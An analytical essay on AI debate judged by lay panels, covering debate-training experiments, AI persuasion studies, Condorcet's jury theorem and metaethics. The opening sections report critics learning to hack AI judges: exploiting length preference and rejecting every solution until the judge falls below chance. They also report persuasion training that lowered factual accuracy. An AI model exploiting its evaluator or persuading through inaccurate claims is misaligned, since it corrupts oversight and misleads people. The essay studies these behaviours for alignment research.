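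The judge in this experiment was in effect a small panel. For every solution, the researchers asked it for eight independent verdicts and set the solver's reward to the share in its favour. Without a critic, the solver still exploited the judge, as one would expect if the eight votes shared the same errors. The improvement came from adding a critic rather than more votes.

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long replies. The researchers acknowledge that a short critique may be unable to explain a subtle error. They now think judge hacking will probably happen by default unless developers restrict the players in some way.

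Another of their experiments tests whether a capable opponent can correct a judge. They used the right answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately in a separate test. Recognising the truth was apparently easier than getting the judge to accept it. The researchers suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

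The clearest example of a debater pushing a judge below chance comes from *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026). This experiment also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematical problems with a weaker AI judge. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, but the critic learned to argue that every solution was wrong. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and by the end it rejected them more often than it accepted them. The same thing happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely. Each result comes from a single training run, and the team calls the results preliminary.

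The proposer could keep improving while its judge got worse because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so the judge only has to accept correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose that 80% of solutions are correct, and that the judge accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones. The judge is then right only 42% of the time, but a correct solution still earns three times as much reward on average as an incorrect one.

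The outcome would be worse for a lay panel that decides by majority vote. If 30% of readers accepted each correct solution and 10% accepted each incorrect one, a large panel would reject every solution and be right only about the 20% that are incorrect. Correct solutions would still get a larger share of votes to accept, but the majority verdict would hide that difference. Debate could therefore be useful for training AI systems even if it is a poor way for a panel to decide a question.

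Wells and colleagues blame part of this failure on the rules, which rewarded the critic for any rejection, justified or not, and gave it the last word. In a debate between two answers, organisers can give both sides the same incentives and randomise who speaks last, so these advantages would not consistently favour the false answer. The team does not yet know whether better rules would solve the problem or whether subtler exploitation would then appear.

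None of these experiments used human judges. Kenton and colleagues warn that where correctness is ambiguous, judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that merely sound plausible. But a lay panel might not fall for some of the tactics that debaters learn in training. Collecting human votes on every training debate would be slow, and Wells and colleagues expect developers to train against an AI judge, perhaps one tuned to agree with people on a small collection of transcripts. Citizens would share only some of the peculiarities that a debater had learned to exploit in this judge.

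### AI persuasion outside debate

There is much more evidence on how far AI systems can move people's opinions when no opponent argues the other side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade them of an assigned position in conversations averaging nine minutes. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points compared with a control group. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

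Jurors would read a transcript rather than talk to the debaters, which may make them harder to move. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Those figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises another study, which found a smaller effect on a question where people have firmer views. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her.

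A shift of a few points would change a large panel's verdict only if the public was almost evenly split on the transcript. The studies are also only a rough guide to votes, because they measured average opinion on a scale, and a seven-point shift on that scale does not necessarily change seven votes in a hundred.

Training for persuasion mattered more than tailoring arguments to individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among possible replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model. Giving models personal information about their audience added less than half a point on average. If the same holds for debates, a lottery that conceals the jurors' identities would do little to make debaters less persuasive.

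The most effective instruction for making models persuasive told them to provide facts and evidence, and models that made more checkable claims persuaded more people. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the density of these claims accounts for about half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness. But across the 466,769 claims that the researchers checked, the training and instructions that increased persuasion systematically reduced accuracy. People apparently responded to the amount of information without being able to tell how much of it was true.

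This finding comes from one-sided persuasion, and in a debate an opponent could benefit from it. A debater that makes more false claims gives the other side more to refute, and jurors who would have believed an unchallenged claim may reject it after seeing the evidence against it. How well this works depends on how many claims the opponent has room to answer. Under the most effective instruction, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, far more than anyone could rebut in the 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed their critic. The political studies also cannot show whether persuasion moved people away from the truth, because most of the opinions they measured were on questions with no agreed correct answer.

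## Whether a question of value has a correct answer

Jurors can beat chance only if there is a right answer for them to find. The experiments on lay judges used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, but people want lay panels for questions of value. Suppose a man asks an AI system to help him cash in his pension and bet all of it at a casino. He is an adult and the plan is legal, but it will probably ruin him. Two AI systems debate whether the system should help, and a panel of 101 votes 71 to 30 that it should. Whether the jury theorem gives anyone a reason to trust that vote depends on what, if anything, makes an answer correct.

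### What the theorem requires

Owen, Grofman and Feld write in *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet* that Condorcet thought the alternatives could be ordered from best to worst, and that a group's task was to choose the best, or "truest", of those available.

The theorem requires only that one of the two answers is correct, and that which one is correct doesn't depend on the panel's size, what the jurors say to each other or how they vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a standard of correctness process-independent. A criminal trial has one, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't before the jury met. For the theorem to apply to the gambler's case, something other than the panel must determine the correct answer there too.

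A moral fact, a social norm or an agreement could make an answer correct, even if nobody can look it up. The theorem therefore doesn't require moral realism, the view that moral facts hold independently of what anyone believes or wants. Realism isn't enough either, because when a panel is asked whether an AI system should help or refuse, a realist may think that neither would be wrong. Neither answer would then be correct, and the organisers would have to ask a different question, such as whether refusing is permissible.

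### What different views of morality imply

For a realist, "the majority is probably right" means the same sort of thing about the gambler as about a medical diagnosis. If the system ought to help him, it ought to do so even if every citizen disagrees. The claim about the majority is then easy to understand but harder to believe, because a whole society can be wrong about a fact that does not depend on its opinions. A realist needs a further reason to think that most jurors will recognise the moral facts, and the theorem does not supply one.

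Constructivists agree that there are moral facts but think that people create them, for instance by agreeing on principles under fair conditions. *The epistemic value of the democratic process* (2008) attributes such a theory to the political philosopher Joshua Cohen, for whom, roughly, an answer is right if ideal democratic agents would all agree on it. The sentence then means that the panel has probably reached the answer those agents would reach. What ideal agents would agree on does not depend on how these 101 people vote, so this reading is not circular.

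A society's existing norms could also serve as the standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such a socially constructed standard is perfectly suitable for jury theorems, provided that the society has settled it before the group decides. Debates about AI might not meet this condition, because people may have settled views on how a bank clerk should treat the gambler but not on how an AI system should. If the panel is itself working out the norm, there is not yet a correct answer for its majority to find.

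The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people both discover the standard and help to create it. He judged a political decision by whether citizens, on reflection, are satisfied with its practical results (Fuerstein 2019, *Epistemic Democracy without Truth*). This is a difficulty for the theorem, which needs a standard independent of the vote, because a decision can influence how people later judge it. Suppose that citizens would come to accept AI systems that help gamblers after living with them for a few years, but would accept systems that refuse just as readily. Then the panel will turn out to have been right whichever way it votes, and the standard is not independent of the vote. Dewey's test could still provide an independent standard if one of the policies would leave people dissatisfied however long they lived with it.

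Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some society or person. If the standards belong to a society, the theorem can still apply, but the organisers must say which society they mean. If a panel is drawn equally from a country whose standards favour helping the gambler and one whose standards favour refusing, the expected vote is an even split, even if nine in ten jurors from each country apply their country's standards correctly. If the standards belong to each person, the majority has no single answer to be right about, and only theorems for voters who track different facts could apply.

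Expressivism seems the hardest view to reconcile with the theorem. Expressivists think that someone who says the system should help is expressing an attitude, such as approval, rather than describing a fact. A. J. Ayer, who defended an early version in the 1930s, concluded that moral judgements are neither true nor false. On his view, the panel's vote shows that 71 people approve of helping and 30 do not, and it makes no sense to add that the 71 are probably right.

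Later expressivists, notably Simon Blackburn, reply that they can speak of moral truth too. They hold that saying "it is true that the system should help" is just another way of saying that it should help. They can also admit that they may be mistaken, meaning that their attitude might change with better information or more careful thought. They can therefore sincerely say that the majority is probably right.

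But the claim that jurors do better than chance then also becomes a moral judgement, because calling a vote correct means endorsing it. Two people with opposite convictions about gamblers would give opposite estimates of the same panel's competence, and nothing outside their moral views would determine which estimate belongs in Condorcet's formula. A realist believes one estimate is correct, but may be no better able to find out which.

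### The dispute among democratic theorists

Political theorists have had much the same argument about elections. In 1958 the economist Duncan Black, who helped revive interest in Condorcet's work, accepted that it makes sense to call a juror's vote correct, because we can at least imagine a test of whether the accused was guilty. He could imagine no such test for elections, and concluded that the probability that a voter is correct has no definite meaning there.

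Black's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports, because a question can have a correct answer that nobody can test. For example, a definite number of people in Paris were asleep when Condorcet's essay appeared, although nobody can now find out how many. The lack of a test therefore doesn't show that voters have no competence to measure, although it does prevent us from measuring it, which is a serious problem.

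Cohen defended a correctness standard in 1986 in response to the political scientist William Riker. According to *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015), Riker had argued that election results are too unstable and ambiguous to reveal any popular will. Cohen replied that a majority vote can be imperfect evidence of what justice or the common good requires. He held that there is a standard of correct decisions independent of current opinion and votes, that voters express beliefs about what that standard requires, and that they adjust those beliefs in light of what others believe.

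Cohen's account sets a demanding standard for jurors deciding a question of conscience. Someone who votes to help the gambler because "that's what I'd want" has expressed a preference, and the theorem doesn't apply to preferences. The 30 jurors in the minority would also have to treat the result as evidence that they were wrong. Cohen was drawing on Rousseau, who held that a citizen outvoted on a law had been mistaken about the general will. Schwartzberg reports that Cohen was already losing confidence in the approach as he wrote the essay, and that he later developed a theory centred on public deliberation instead.

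More recent defenders of a standard have said little about what it is. Fuerstein finds this in Hélène Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013), Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann's *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018) and David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008). He quotes Estlund and Landemore as allowing that "correct" might refer to anything from objective truth to a temporary, culture-dependent construct. They add that people would not exchange reasons unless they thought there was something to figure out. This fairly describes how people argue, including anyone who takes an AI debate about the gambler seriously, but it shows only that they believe the question has an answer.

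Leaving the standard open lets these theorists argue for democracy without first settling what is just, but it also makes it easy to choose convenient examples. Landemore argues that large groups solve problems well because their members think in different ways, and her main illustration is a town trying to reduce muggings on a bridge. Fuerstein objects that everyone in the town wants fewer muggings, whereas political questions are typically hard because people disagree about goals and trade-offs. The gambler's case is closer to what he has in mind, because two jurors could agree on exactly what would happen to the man and still vote differently.

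Estlund shows in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that someone can accept a standard of correctness without accepting the jury theorem. He argues that democracy needs some connection to correct answers, but he considers the obstacles to using the theorem "fatal". One of his objections is that shared prejudices can make voters less likely to be right than if they guessed at random. Another is that a voter's competence depends on how the organisers divide up the options.

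Figures from *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) illustrate the second objection. The paper extends the theorem to votes among several options, where the option with the most votes wins. Suppose the right course is to help the gambler after a week's delay, and each juror independently chooses this with probability 0.40, immediate help with probability 0.35 and refusal with probability 0.25. The correct option then wins outright 69% of the time in a panel of 101 and 96.5% of the time in a panel of 1,001. Now suppose the jurors' views and the correct answer stay the same, but the organisers ask only whether the system should insist on a delay, and everyone who prefers another option votes no. By Condorcet's formula, a panel of 101 is then right about 2% of the time.

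Other critics doubt that much of politics has any standard of correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Russell Muirhead's 2014 criticism of Landemore as an example, and Gerald Gaus (2011) on which political claims Estlund can treat as true or false. Schwartzberg suspects that few of the questions facing democracies have right answers. People who argue about welfare policy, for example, may disagree about whether to aim at less poverty or less fraud, and no prediction can settle that. She would still treat votes as judgements that deserve respect, but without assuming an independent standard. Such respect would be a good reason to convene a lay panel, though it would give no reason to think the panel's verdict is accurate.

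### Letting the vote define the answer

The jury theorem assumes that an answer is correct independently of what the panel decides, so these difficulties cannot be avoided by defining the correct answer as whatever the panel decides. List and Goodin describe a position close to this, pure proceduralism, on which an outcome is right because it came from the right procedure. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* likewise argues for a purely procedural account in place of what it calls the standard account, on which a correct decision exists independently of the process. Such views may still explain why people should accept a verdict.

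Suppose three jurors ignore the debate and toss fair coins. If the majority is correct by definition, the panel is always right. Each juror agrees with the majority, and so counts as correct, with probability 0.75. With 101 coin-tossers the panel is still always right, although each juror's competence falls to 0.54. Adding jurors cannot make the panel more reliable, and a single juror deciding alone would also always be right. A second panel that tossed coins and reached the opposite verdict would be correct too.

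A more plausible proposal is to define the correct answer as the one most citizens would choose after reading the transcript. This standard is independent of the panel, which is only a sample of the public. But, as in Kohli's test of AI judges, defining the correct answer by majority opinion rules out in advance any case that misleads the majority. If one side won over most citizens by exploiting a common prejudice, its answer would be correct by definition.

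For a transcript to be misleading, the standard of correctness has to depend on something the debaters cannot change, such as what citizens would conclude after hearing every relevant argument and thinking it over carefully. Defining correctness this way is a form of constructivism, and it means that most jurors could again be wrong.

### Whether anyone can check moral competence

Even if the gambler question has a correct answer, the organisers still need to know whether jurors are more likely than not to find it. To count the correct votes, they would first have to decide whether the system should help, and the count would be only as reliable as that decision. Estlund made this point against the jury theorem in 1993. Voters' average competence might well exceed one half, but nobody could establish this publicly without independent access to the truth.

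Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, compares the problem to one that chemists faced when they first measured temperature. They needed an accurate thermometer to find out how hot the water was, but they couldn't check the thermometer without already knowing the water's temperature.

One response is for organisers to examine the process instead of the result, checking that jurors read the transcript, voted sincerely and were not misled by obvious lies. Williams argues that this is not precise enough, citing the 2016 Brexit referendum. Campaign lies made the referendum less reliable, other things being equal, but without already knowing which result was correct, nobody can tell whether the lies changed a right result into a wrong one. The lies might even have led people who were sincerely mistaken to vote for the correct option. Similarly, catching the winning debater in a lie shows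 an organiser that the debate was flawed, but not that the panel's verdict was wrong.

The votes themselves give little evidence of whether each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Williams discusses a suggestion by Goodin and Estlund that one can infer competence from the size of a majority. If 98% of independent voters agree, each was right with a probability of either about 0.98 or about 0.02. Goodin and Estlund find both figures implausible and suspect that the voters were not independent. With 71 votes to 30, the two possibilities are about 0.7 and 0.3, and both are plausible.

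One could also test the panel on easy cases. Estlund proposes judging democracies by how well they avoid what he calls primary bads (war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide), and treating success there as evidence of competence elsewhere. Williams replies that a thermometer may be accurate at boiling point and nowhere else, and that voters may take more care to avoid catastrophes than to get ordinary decisions right. The objection seems even stronger for lay panels. A panel could start by judging whether an AI system should help someone steal a neighbour's pension, but that question is easy because nearly everyone has the same convictions about theft. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of competence on questions where people's convictions conflict.

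Using factual questions as a substitute has a similar problem. Williams describes a study by William Berger and Adam Sales, which found that American voters since 1980 had more often than not chosen the presidential candidate who was better for economic growth. This is evidence that voters are competent about growth, but in some elections other considerations matter more. Similarly, jurors who can tell which of two statements about nuclear fusion is true have not shown that they can weigh a man's freedom against his welfare.

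Williams thinks the most promising approach is the one that eventually worked for temperature. Scientists began with the feeling of hot and cold, built crude instruments that roughly agreed with it, and then used the instruments to correct the feeling. Later they found that the boiling point of water was less constant than they had assumed and switched to the temperature of steam. Organisers could likewise revise their opinion of the panel when its verdicts seem clearly wrong, and their opinion of the answer when a panel that has done well disagrees with them. The result would be a coherent set of beliefs, which is worth having, but coherence would not establish the probability above one half that Condorcet's formula requires.

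### What lasting disagreement shows

Some people take persistent moral disagreement as evidence that voters cannot find moral facts. Ingham (2013), in *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, asks whether arguments for the reliability of democracy are compatible with the common view that disagreement about laws and policies is permanent. Proponents of these arguments try not to presuppose any controversial view of what democracies should decide, much as a good argument for a study's design does not presuppose the hypothesis under test. Permanent disagreement makes this restraint necessary, but it also raises doubts about voters' competence.

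Suppose the public divides 60 to 40 on every one of a large set of moral questions, each with a correct answer. A randomly chosen citizen is then right between 40% of the time, if the majority is always wrong, and 60% of the time, if it is always right. A large panel could be anything from always wrong to always right. Disagreement limits how competent individuals can be on average, but a public that is far from unanimous could still produce highly accurate majorities.

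Disagreement between majorities is more informative. Fuerstein cites surveys in which Americans opposed same-sex marriage by 60% to 31% in 2004 and supported it by 61% to 31% in 2019. A large panel drawn from the public would almost certainly have voted against it in 2004 and for it in 2019. If the correct answer was the same in both years, one of those verdicts was wrong despite its large majority. A relativist could say that each verdict was right by the standards of its time.

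In general, if two panels reach opposite verdicts on a share D of questions, and each question has one correct answer that applies to both, then exactly one panel is wrong each time they differ. Their average accuracy is therefore at most

1 − D/2.

Suppose panels in two countries give different answers to 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If each question has one correct answer, exactly one panel is right whenever they differ. Their average accuracy is therefore between 20%, if both are wrong whenever they agree, and 80%, if both are right whenever they agree. The panels cannot both be nearly infallible, as large panels would be if Condorcet's conditions held, but this does not show that either does worse than chance. These limits assume that the correct answer is the same in both countries, which a realist about value can deny for some questions. For example, it may be wrong to help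 a gambler risk his pension where losing it would leave him destitute, but acceptable where the state would still support him.

Organisers could use the same reasoning to test a panel without knowing any correct answers, by having two panels read the same arguments with the debaters in opposite orders. The order cannot affect whether the system should help, so if the two panels' verdicts differed on 30% of questions, at least 15% of all the verdicts would be wrong. This test can expose an unreliable procedure, but not a prejudice that most citizens share.

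The change of opinion on same-sex marriage may also mean that debates have limits as moral evidence. Fuerstein argues that the rational arguments for equality had not changed since at least the 1960s, and that people changed their minds through the experience of living in a society where gay people were visible and had more rights. If he is right, a transcript could contain every relevant argument and still not give jurors what they need to judge well.

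### Ambiguous questions and questions with no answer

Voters can split without disagreeing about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that in politics the problem is often that the question is ambiguous, not that it lacks a correct answer. In a presidential election, for instance, it may be unclear whether voters should choose the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

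The gambler question is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose 60% of jurors take it to mean "would helping be good for him?" and 40% take it to mean "is he entitled to help?" All of them might agree that helping would be bad for him and that he is entitled to it. The panel would still vote 60 to 40 against helping, although the jurors disagree only about what the question means. The organisers can solve this by rewording the question, and the theorem can then apply.

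Rewording a question does not help if it has no correct answer. The Encyclopedia's example is judgements of taste, which might merely express desires. If two AI systems debated whether coffee tastes better than tea, the organisers could specify the beans and the water temperature, but a majority for coffee would still not be evidence that the tea drinkers were mistaken. The different views of morality differ on whether any moral questions are like this. Ambiguity is easier to detect, because the organisers can ask jurors what they took the question to mean.

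### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Most practical questions mix facts and values. Suppose everyone agrees that the system should help the gambler only if he understands how likely he is to lose his money, and only if an adult who understands such a risk is entitled to help with a plan that harms nobody else. The first condition is factual and the second evaluative. Three jurors might answer as follows:

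| | Does he understand the risk? | Is such an adult entitled to help? | Should the system help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each juror's are consistent. If the panel votes on the two parts and draws the conclusion from the results, it decides that the system should help, but if it votes directly on the whole question, it decides that the system should refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls these the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, and explains that which is more accurate depends roughly on whether jurors are better at judging the parts or the conclusion.

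If both parts have correct answers, each juror might have a 70% chance of judging each part correctly, independently of the other part and of the other jurors. When the correct answer to both parts is yes, a juror who combines their own two answers reaches the right conclusion only by getting both right, which happens 49% of the time. A majority vote on the whole question is then right 48.5% of the time with three jurors, and only 42% with 101. If the jurors vote on each part separately, a panel of three gets both right 61.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 almost always does.

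Voting on the whole is sometimes more accurate than voting on the parts. If the man understands the risk but is not entitled to help, three jurors are right 88.6% of the time when they vote on the whole and 83.1% when they vote on the parts. Some of the extra accuracy is luck, because a juror who wrongly thinks that the man does not understand the risk will correctly vote against helping, whether or not they think he is entitled to help. The Encyclopedia notes that being right for the right reasons can matter, as when a court has to justify its sentence. It would also matter here if developers intended to apply the panel's reasoning to other cases.

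These percentages make sense only if the evaluative part of the question has a correct answer. Even if it has none, the whole question may still have one. If the man does not understand the risk, the system should refuse, whatever one thinks about the rights of adults who do understand. If he does understand it, the answer depends on the evaluative part, so the majority cannot be right or wrong about the whole question. A separate vote on the factual part would at least show whether the panel believes he understands the risk.

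Splitting the question still leaves some value judgements on the factual side. The example assumes that everyone accepts the two conditions, but someone might think the system should help even a confused adult, or should never help anyone gamble away a pension. The choice between the two ways of voting can also decide the outcome, as it does for the three jurors in the table. Organisers who see the votes before choosing a procedure could therefore pick the verdict themselves.

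## What a vote shows when there is no shared correct answer

If no answer to the gambler question is correct for everyone, a vote of 71 to 30 for helping him cannot show that the 30 were probably mistaken. It might still show that helping is right for most people by their own values, or that most citizens would favour it after hearing both sides. Both are claims about the public, and the organisers can ask how reliably a panel's majority gets them right.

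### A different right answer for each juror

Even when there is no shared correct answer, jurors can be wrong about which answer fits their own values. Suppose Anna cares more about people's freedom to run their own lives than about protecting them from bad choices, and would say so after a week's thought. Much of the transcript is about the man's empty pension account, and after reading it she votes that the system should refuse, which is the wrong answer by her own values. In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the fact she missed a voter-specific truth, meaning a fact about what is right or best for one particular voter.

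The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Nicholas Miller (1986) and List and Spiekermann (2016) with conjecturing jury theorems for votes with no shared correct answer. The premises resemble Condorcet's. Each voter has one right option out of two, but it is not the same option for everyone. Each voter is more likely than not to recognise their own right option, and the votes are independent given which option is right for each voter. The collectively correct option is defined as the one that is right for most voters. A majority vote can then become more likely to select that option as the group grows.

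To see why, let a be the share of the public for whom helping is right, and p the probability that a juror judges their own values correctly. A randomly chosen juror votes to help with probability

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(p − ½).

On the left, the first term covers jurors who rightly vote to help, and the second covers jurors who should have voted to refuse but misjudged themselves. The right-hand side is above one half whenever a and p both are. With a = 0.6 and p = 0.7, a juror votes to help with probability only 0.54. A panel of 101 then finds the option that is right for most people 79% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 does so more than 99% of the time. If helping were right for everyone, jurors with the same self-knowledge would vote for it with probability 0.7, and the panel could be about thirty times smaller for the same reliability.

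Mistakes on opposite sides can cancel out. Suppose helping is right for Anna and Ben, refusing is right for Carla, and each has a 70% chance of judging their own values correctly. There is a 49% chance that Anna and Ben both vote to help. There is a further 12.6% chance that one of them wrongly votes to refuse but Carla wrongly votes to help, so the majority still favours helping. In total, the panel reaches the result that is right for most of its members 61.6% of the time, which is below the 70% accuracy of each member.

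The Encyclopedia points out that the correct option can change as voters join, because what is right for most of a small group may not be right for most of a larger one. Organisers of a lay panel presumably care about what is right for most of the public. Even if all jurors knew their own values perfectly, a panel of eleven would side with a 60% majority of the public only 75% of the time, because the lottery would sometimes select mostly people from the other 40%.

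### When one side knows its own mind better

The calculation above assumes that both camps judge their own values equally well. Goodin and Spiekermann (2014), in *Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy*, drop this assumption. They imagine a small elite and a larger mass of people with opposed interests, where members of the elite are better at recognising what is good for them. If the two groups have E and M members, and their members recognise their own interests with probabilities e and m, the masses can expect to win a large election only if

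m > ½ + (E/M)(e − ½).

An elite one fifth the size of the masses, whose members are right 70% of the time, loses only if the masses are right more than 54% of the time. In a vote between 21 members of the elite and 100 of the masses, the masses win 56% of the time if each is right 55% of the time, but only 28% of the time if each is right 51% of the time. Goodin and Spiekermann suggest that the masses first hold a ballot among themselves and then all vote for the winner, which raises their chances to 84% and 58% respectively. This strategy works only if people know who shares their interests, and jurors who vote in secret without conferring could not use it.

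The transcript of an AI debate affects how well people on each side understand what they want. Suppose again that helping is right for 60% of the public. If a transcript makes the issue so clear to the other 40% that 90% of them vote by their own values, while still only 70% of the majority do, the share voting to help is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. A large panel will then usually choose the option that is wrong for most people. A debater could therefore win without changing anyone's values, by confusing people whose values favor the other side about what they want.

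Organisers could instead ask jurors what they think is right for most people. All jurors then share one correct answer, so Condorcet's theorem applies in its usual form. The Encyclopedia calls it an open question whether voters find the collective answer more easily by judging it directly or by each judging what is right for themselves. In the original 60/40 example, jurors who vote by their own values choose the collectively correct option 54% of the time, so independent guesses about what is right for most people would do better if they were correct more than 54% of the time. But people often get their impressions of public opinion from the same news reports, so their guesses could be wrong together.

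Conflicting values can also spoil a vote when the voters would agree if they knew the facts. *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) describes an election between two candidates. Everyone would prefer a much more able candidate, but voters would divide by ideology if the two were about equally able. Each voter has only a private hint of how large the difference is. Voters who care only about the result reason that their vote matters only if the other votes are tied. If the others are voting by their hints, a tie suggests that the candidates are about equally able, in which case each voter would want to choose by ideology. In the equilibria Odora studies, voters in a large election vote almost entirely by ideology. When the prior chance of disagreement is at least one in three, even a very large electorate cannot be relied on to choose the candidate whom everyone would prefer.

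Lay jurors probably would not reason this way. The Encyclopedia notes that many voters want to express their sincere opinion, and that this wish easily outweighs the tiny chance of deciding the result. Jurors who read one transcript also have less private information than Odora's voters. But the model shows that a panel can fail on a question with a shared correct answer merely because its members suspect there isn't one.

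### How much is at stake for each person

The economist Joseph McMurray observes that where interests conflict, democracy can play a utilitarian role by favouring large groups over small ones. But the larger group may have less to lose. Suppose an AI developer must decide whether its system should help people cash in their pensions at once or only after a week's delay. For 90 people in every 100, immediate help avoids a minor inconvenience, worth one unit of welfare. The other ten would gamble the money away and lose 50 units each. If everyone recognises their own interests, they vote 90 to 10 for immediate help, which brings gains of 90 units and losses of 500. Larger panels would choose immediate help even more reliably.

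The Encyclopedia raises this objection to defining the collectively correct option by counting the people it suits. The alternative is to add up how well each option suits each person. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, shows that a large group can choose well by this standard even with poor information. In his model, people rate each option with some error, and nobody knows exactly how to convert one person's units of welfare into another's. If the errors and the conversion rates are independent from person to person, and neither is biased on average, the option with the highest average rating will probably produce close to the greatest possible welfare.

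Pivato also calculates how many people are enough. To keep the chance of falling more than δ short of the best possible average welfare below f, it suffices to have

8(M²σ_c² + σ_ε²) / (fδ²)

people. Here M limits how large the ratings can be, σ_c² is the variance of the conversion rates, and σ_ε² is the variance of the errors. In his example, welfare runs from −9 to 9, and 600,000 people give a 99% chance of coming within 0.2 units of the best average. With the same assumptions, 101 people have a 90% chance of coming within about 4.9 units, more than a quarter of the scale. This is only a guarantee, and the actual result could be much better, but it concerns the welfare of those 101 people rather than the public.

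A majority vote uses less information than ratings do. Pivato finds that a majority choosing between two options picks the one with more total welfare exactly when the median and mean of people's gains from one option over the other have the same sign. In the pension example, the median person gains one unit from immediate help but the mean is a loss of 4.1, so the majority chooses the worse option. The signs always match if the mean is larger than the standard deviation, and very probably match in a large population whose gains follow a bell curve with a nonzero mean. They can differ when a few people have far more at stake than everyone else.

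Asking jurors how much they care could correct this, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate. Pivato discusses a partial remedy, which is to rescale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1. With only two options, each person's favourite then scores 1 and the other 0, so adding up the ratings gives the same result as a majority vote. Whether that result maximises welfare depends on how strongly each side feels, and in the pension example the losers have fifty times as much at stake as the winners.

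The shared transcript is a problem here too. If a vivid story about a ruined gambler leads every juror to overestimate the harm, their errors are not independent, and averaging does not remove them. Many of the questions that people might put to a lay panel also mostly affect the welfare of people who are not jurors. A gambler whose pension is at risk is not on the panel, so a sum of the jurors' interests would leave out his.

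### The panel as an opinion poll

On a more modest reading, the vote estimates what the public would think after a good debate, since the organisers draw the jurors by lot and the panel is therefore a sample of the public. This estimate can be accurate or inaccurate even if there is no correct answer about what the AI system should do. The reading does not require voter-specific truths or units of welfare.

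Suppose that 55% of the public would favour helping the gambler after a good debate. The share of a 101-member panel that favours it typically differs from 55% by √(0.55 × 0.45/101), or about five percentage points. The panel chooses the other side only if its share falls at least that far below 55%, so it agrees with the public about 84% of the time. A panel of 1,001 would agree 99.9% of the time.

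This calculation assumes that any good debate would leave the same 55% in favour. In practice, one debate might include a memorable example and another might not, and the public's reaction would vary. Let x be the share of the public who would favour helping after a particular debate, with mean μ and standard deviation τ across good debates. Two things then make the panel's vote share vary: which debate takes place, and which citizens the lottery selects. For a panel of n jurors, the variance is

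τ² + [μ(1 − μ) − τ²]/n.

The first term is the variance between debates. The second is the sampling variance, which is the average of x(1 − x) divided by n. Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows.

With μ = 0.55 and τ = 0.08, the variance between debates is 0.0064. For 101 jurors, the sampling variance is 0.2411/101, or about 0.0024. The total is 0.0088, so the standard deviation is 9.4 points instead of five. If x roughly follows a bell curve, the panel's majority favours helping about 70% of the time instead of 84%. With an unlimited number of jurors, the sampling variance disappears but the standard deviation of eight points between debates remains, so the 70% rises only to about 73%.

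| Jurors | Every debate leaves 55% in favour | The share varies by 8 points between debates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 62% |
| 31 | 71% | 66% |
| 101 | 84% | 70% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 73% |

The correlation between jurors' votes in this example is only 0.0064/0.2475, or about 0.03. That is much lower than the 0.11 in the earlier 80/20 example, but it still makes 101 jurors equivalent to only about 28 independent votes. The variation between debates has a large effect here because the public is closely divided. If 65% favoured helping on average, a very large panel would agree with the average 97% of the time, even with the same variation between debates.

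The eight-point figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much the public's verdict on a question of value varies from one AI debate to another. If the true figure were three points, a very large panel would side with the 55% about 95% of the time. If it were 15 points, such a panel would do so 63% of the time, and most of the jurors on a panel of 101 would add very little.

### Which debate shows what people really think

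The calculation treats the average over good debates as the public's considered view, but the average may not deserve that status. Suppose organisers hold two honest and equally thorough debates about the gambler. The first opens with the right to make one's own mistakes, and the second with the people who depend on his pension. After the first debate, 58% of the public would favour helping him, and after the second, 46%. The average is 52%, although neither debate would leave 52% in favour. Two more debates that open with the people who depend on his pension would probably bring the average below 50%.

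If one debate had left out an important argument, the organisers could give more weight to the other. They can't do this when both debates contain the same arguments in a different order, because neither order is a better guide to what people think. At most 46% of the public would favour helping after both debates, and at most 42% would favour refusing after both, so neither side has a majority that holds in both orders. A panel that watched the first debate would probably report a majority for helping, but that majority would be due to the opening speech.

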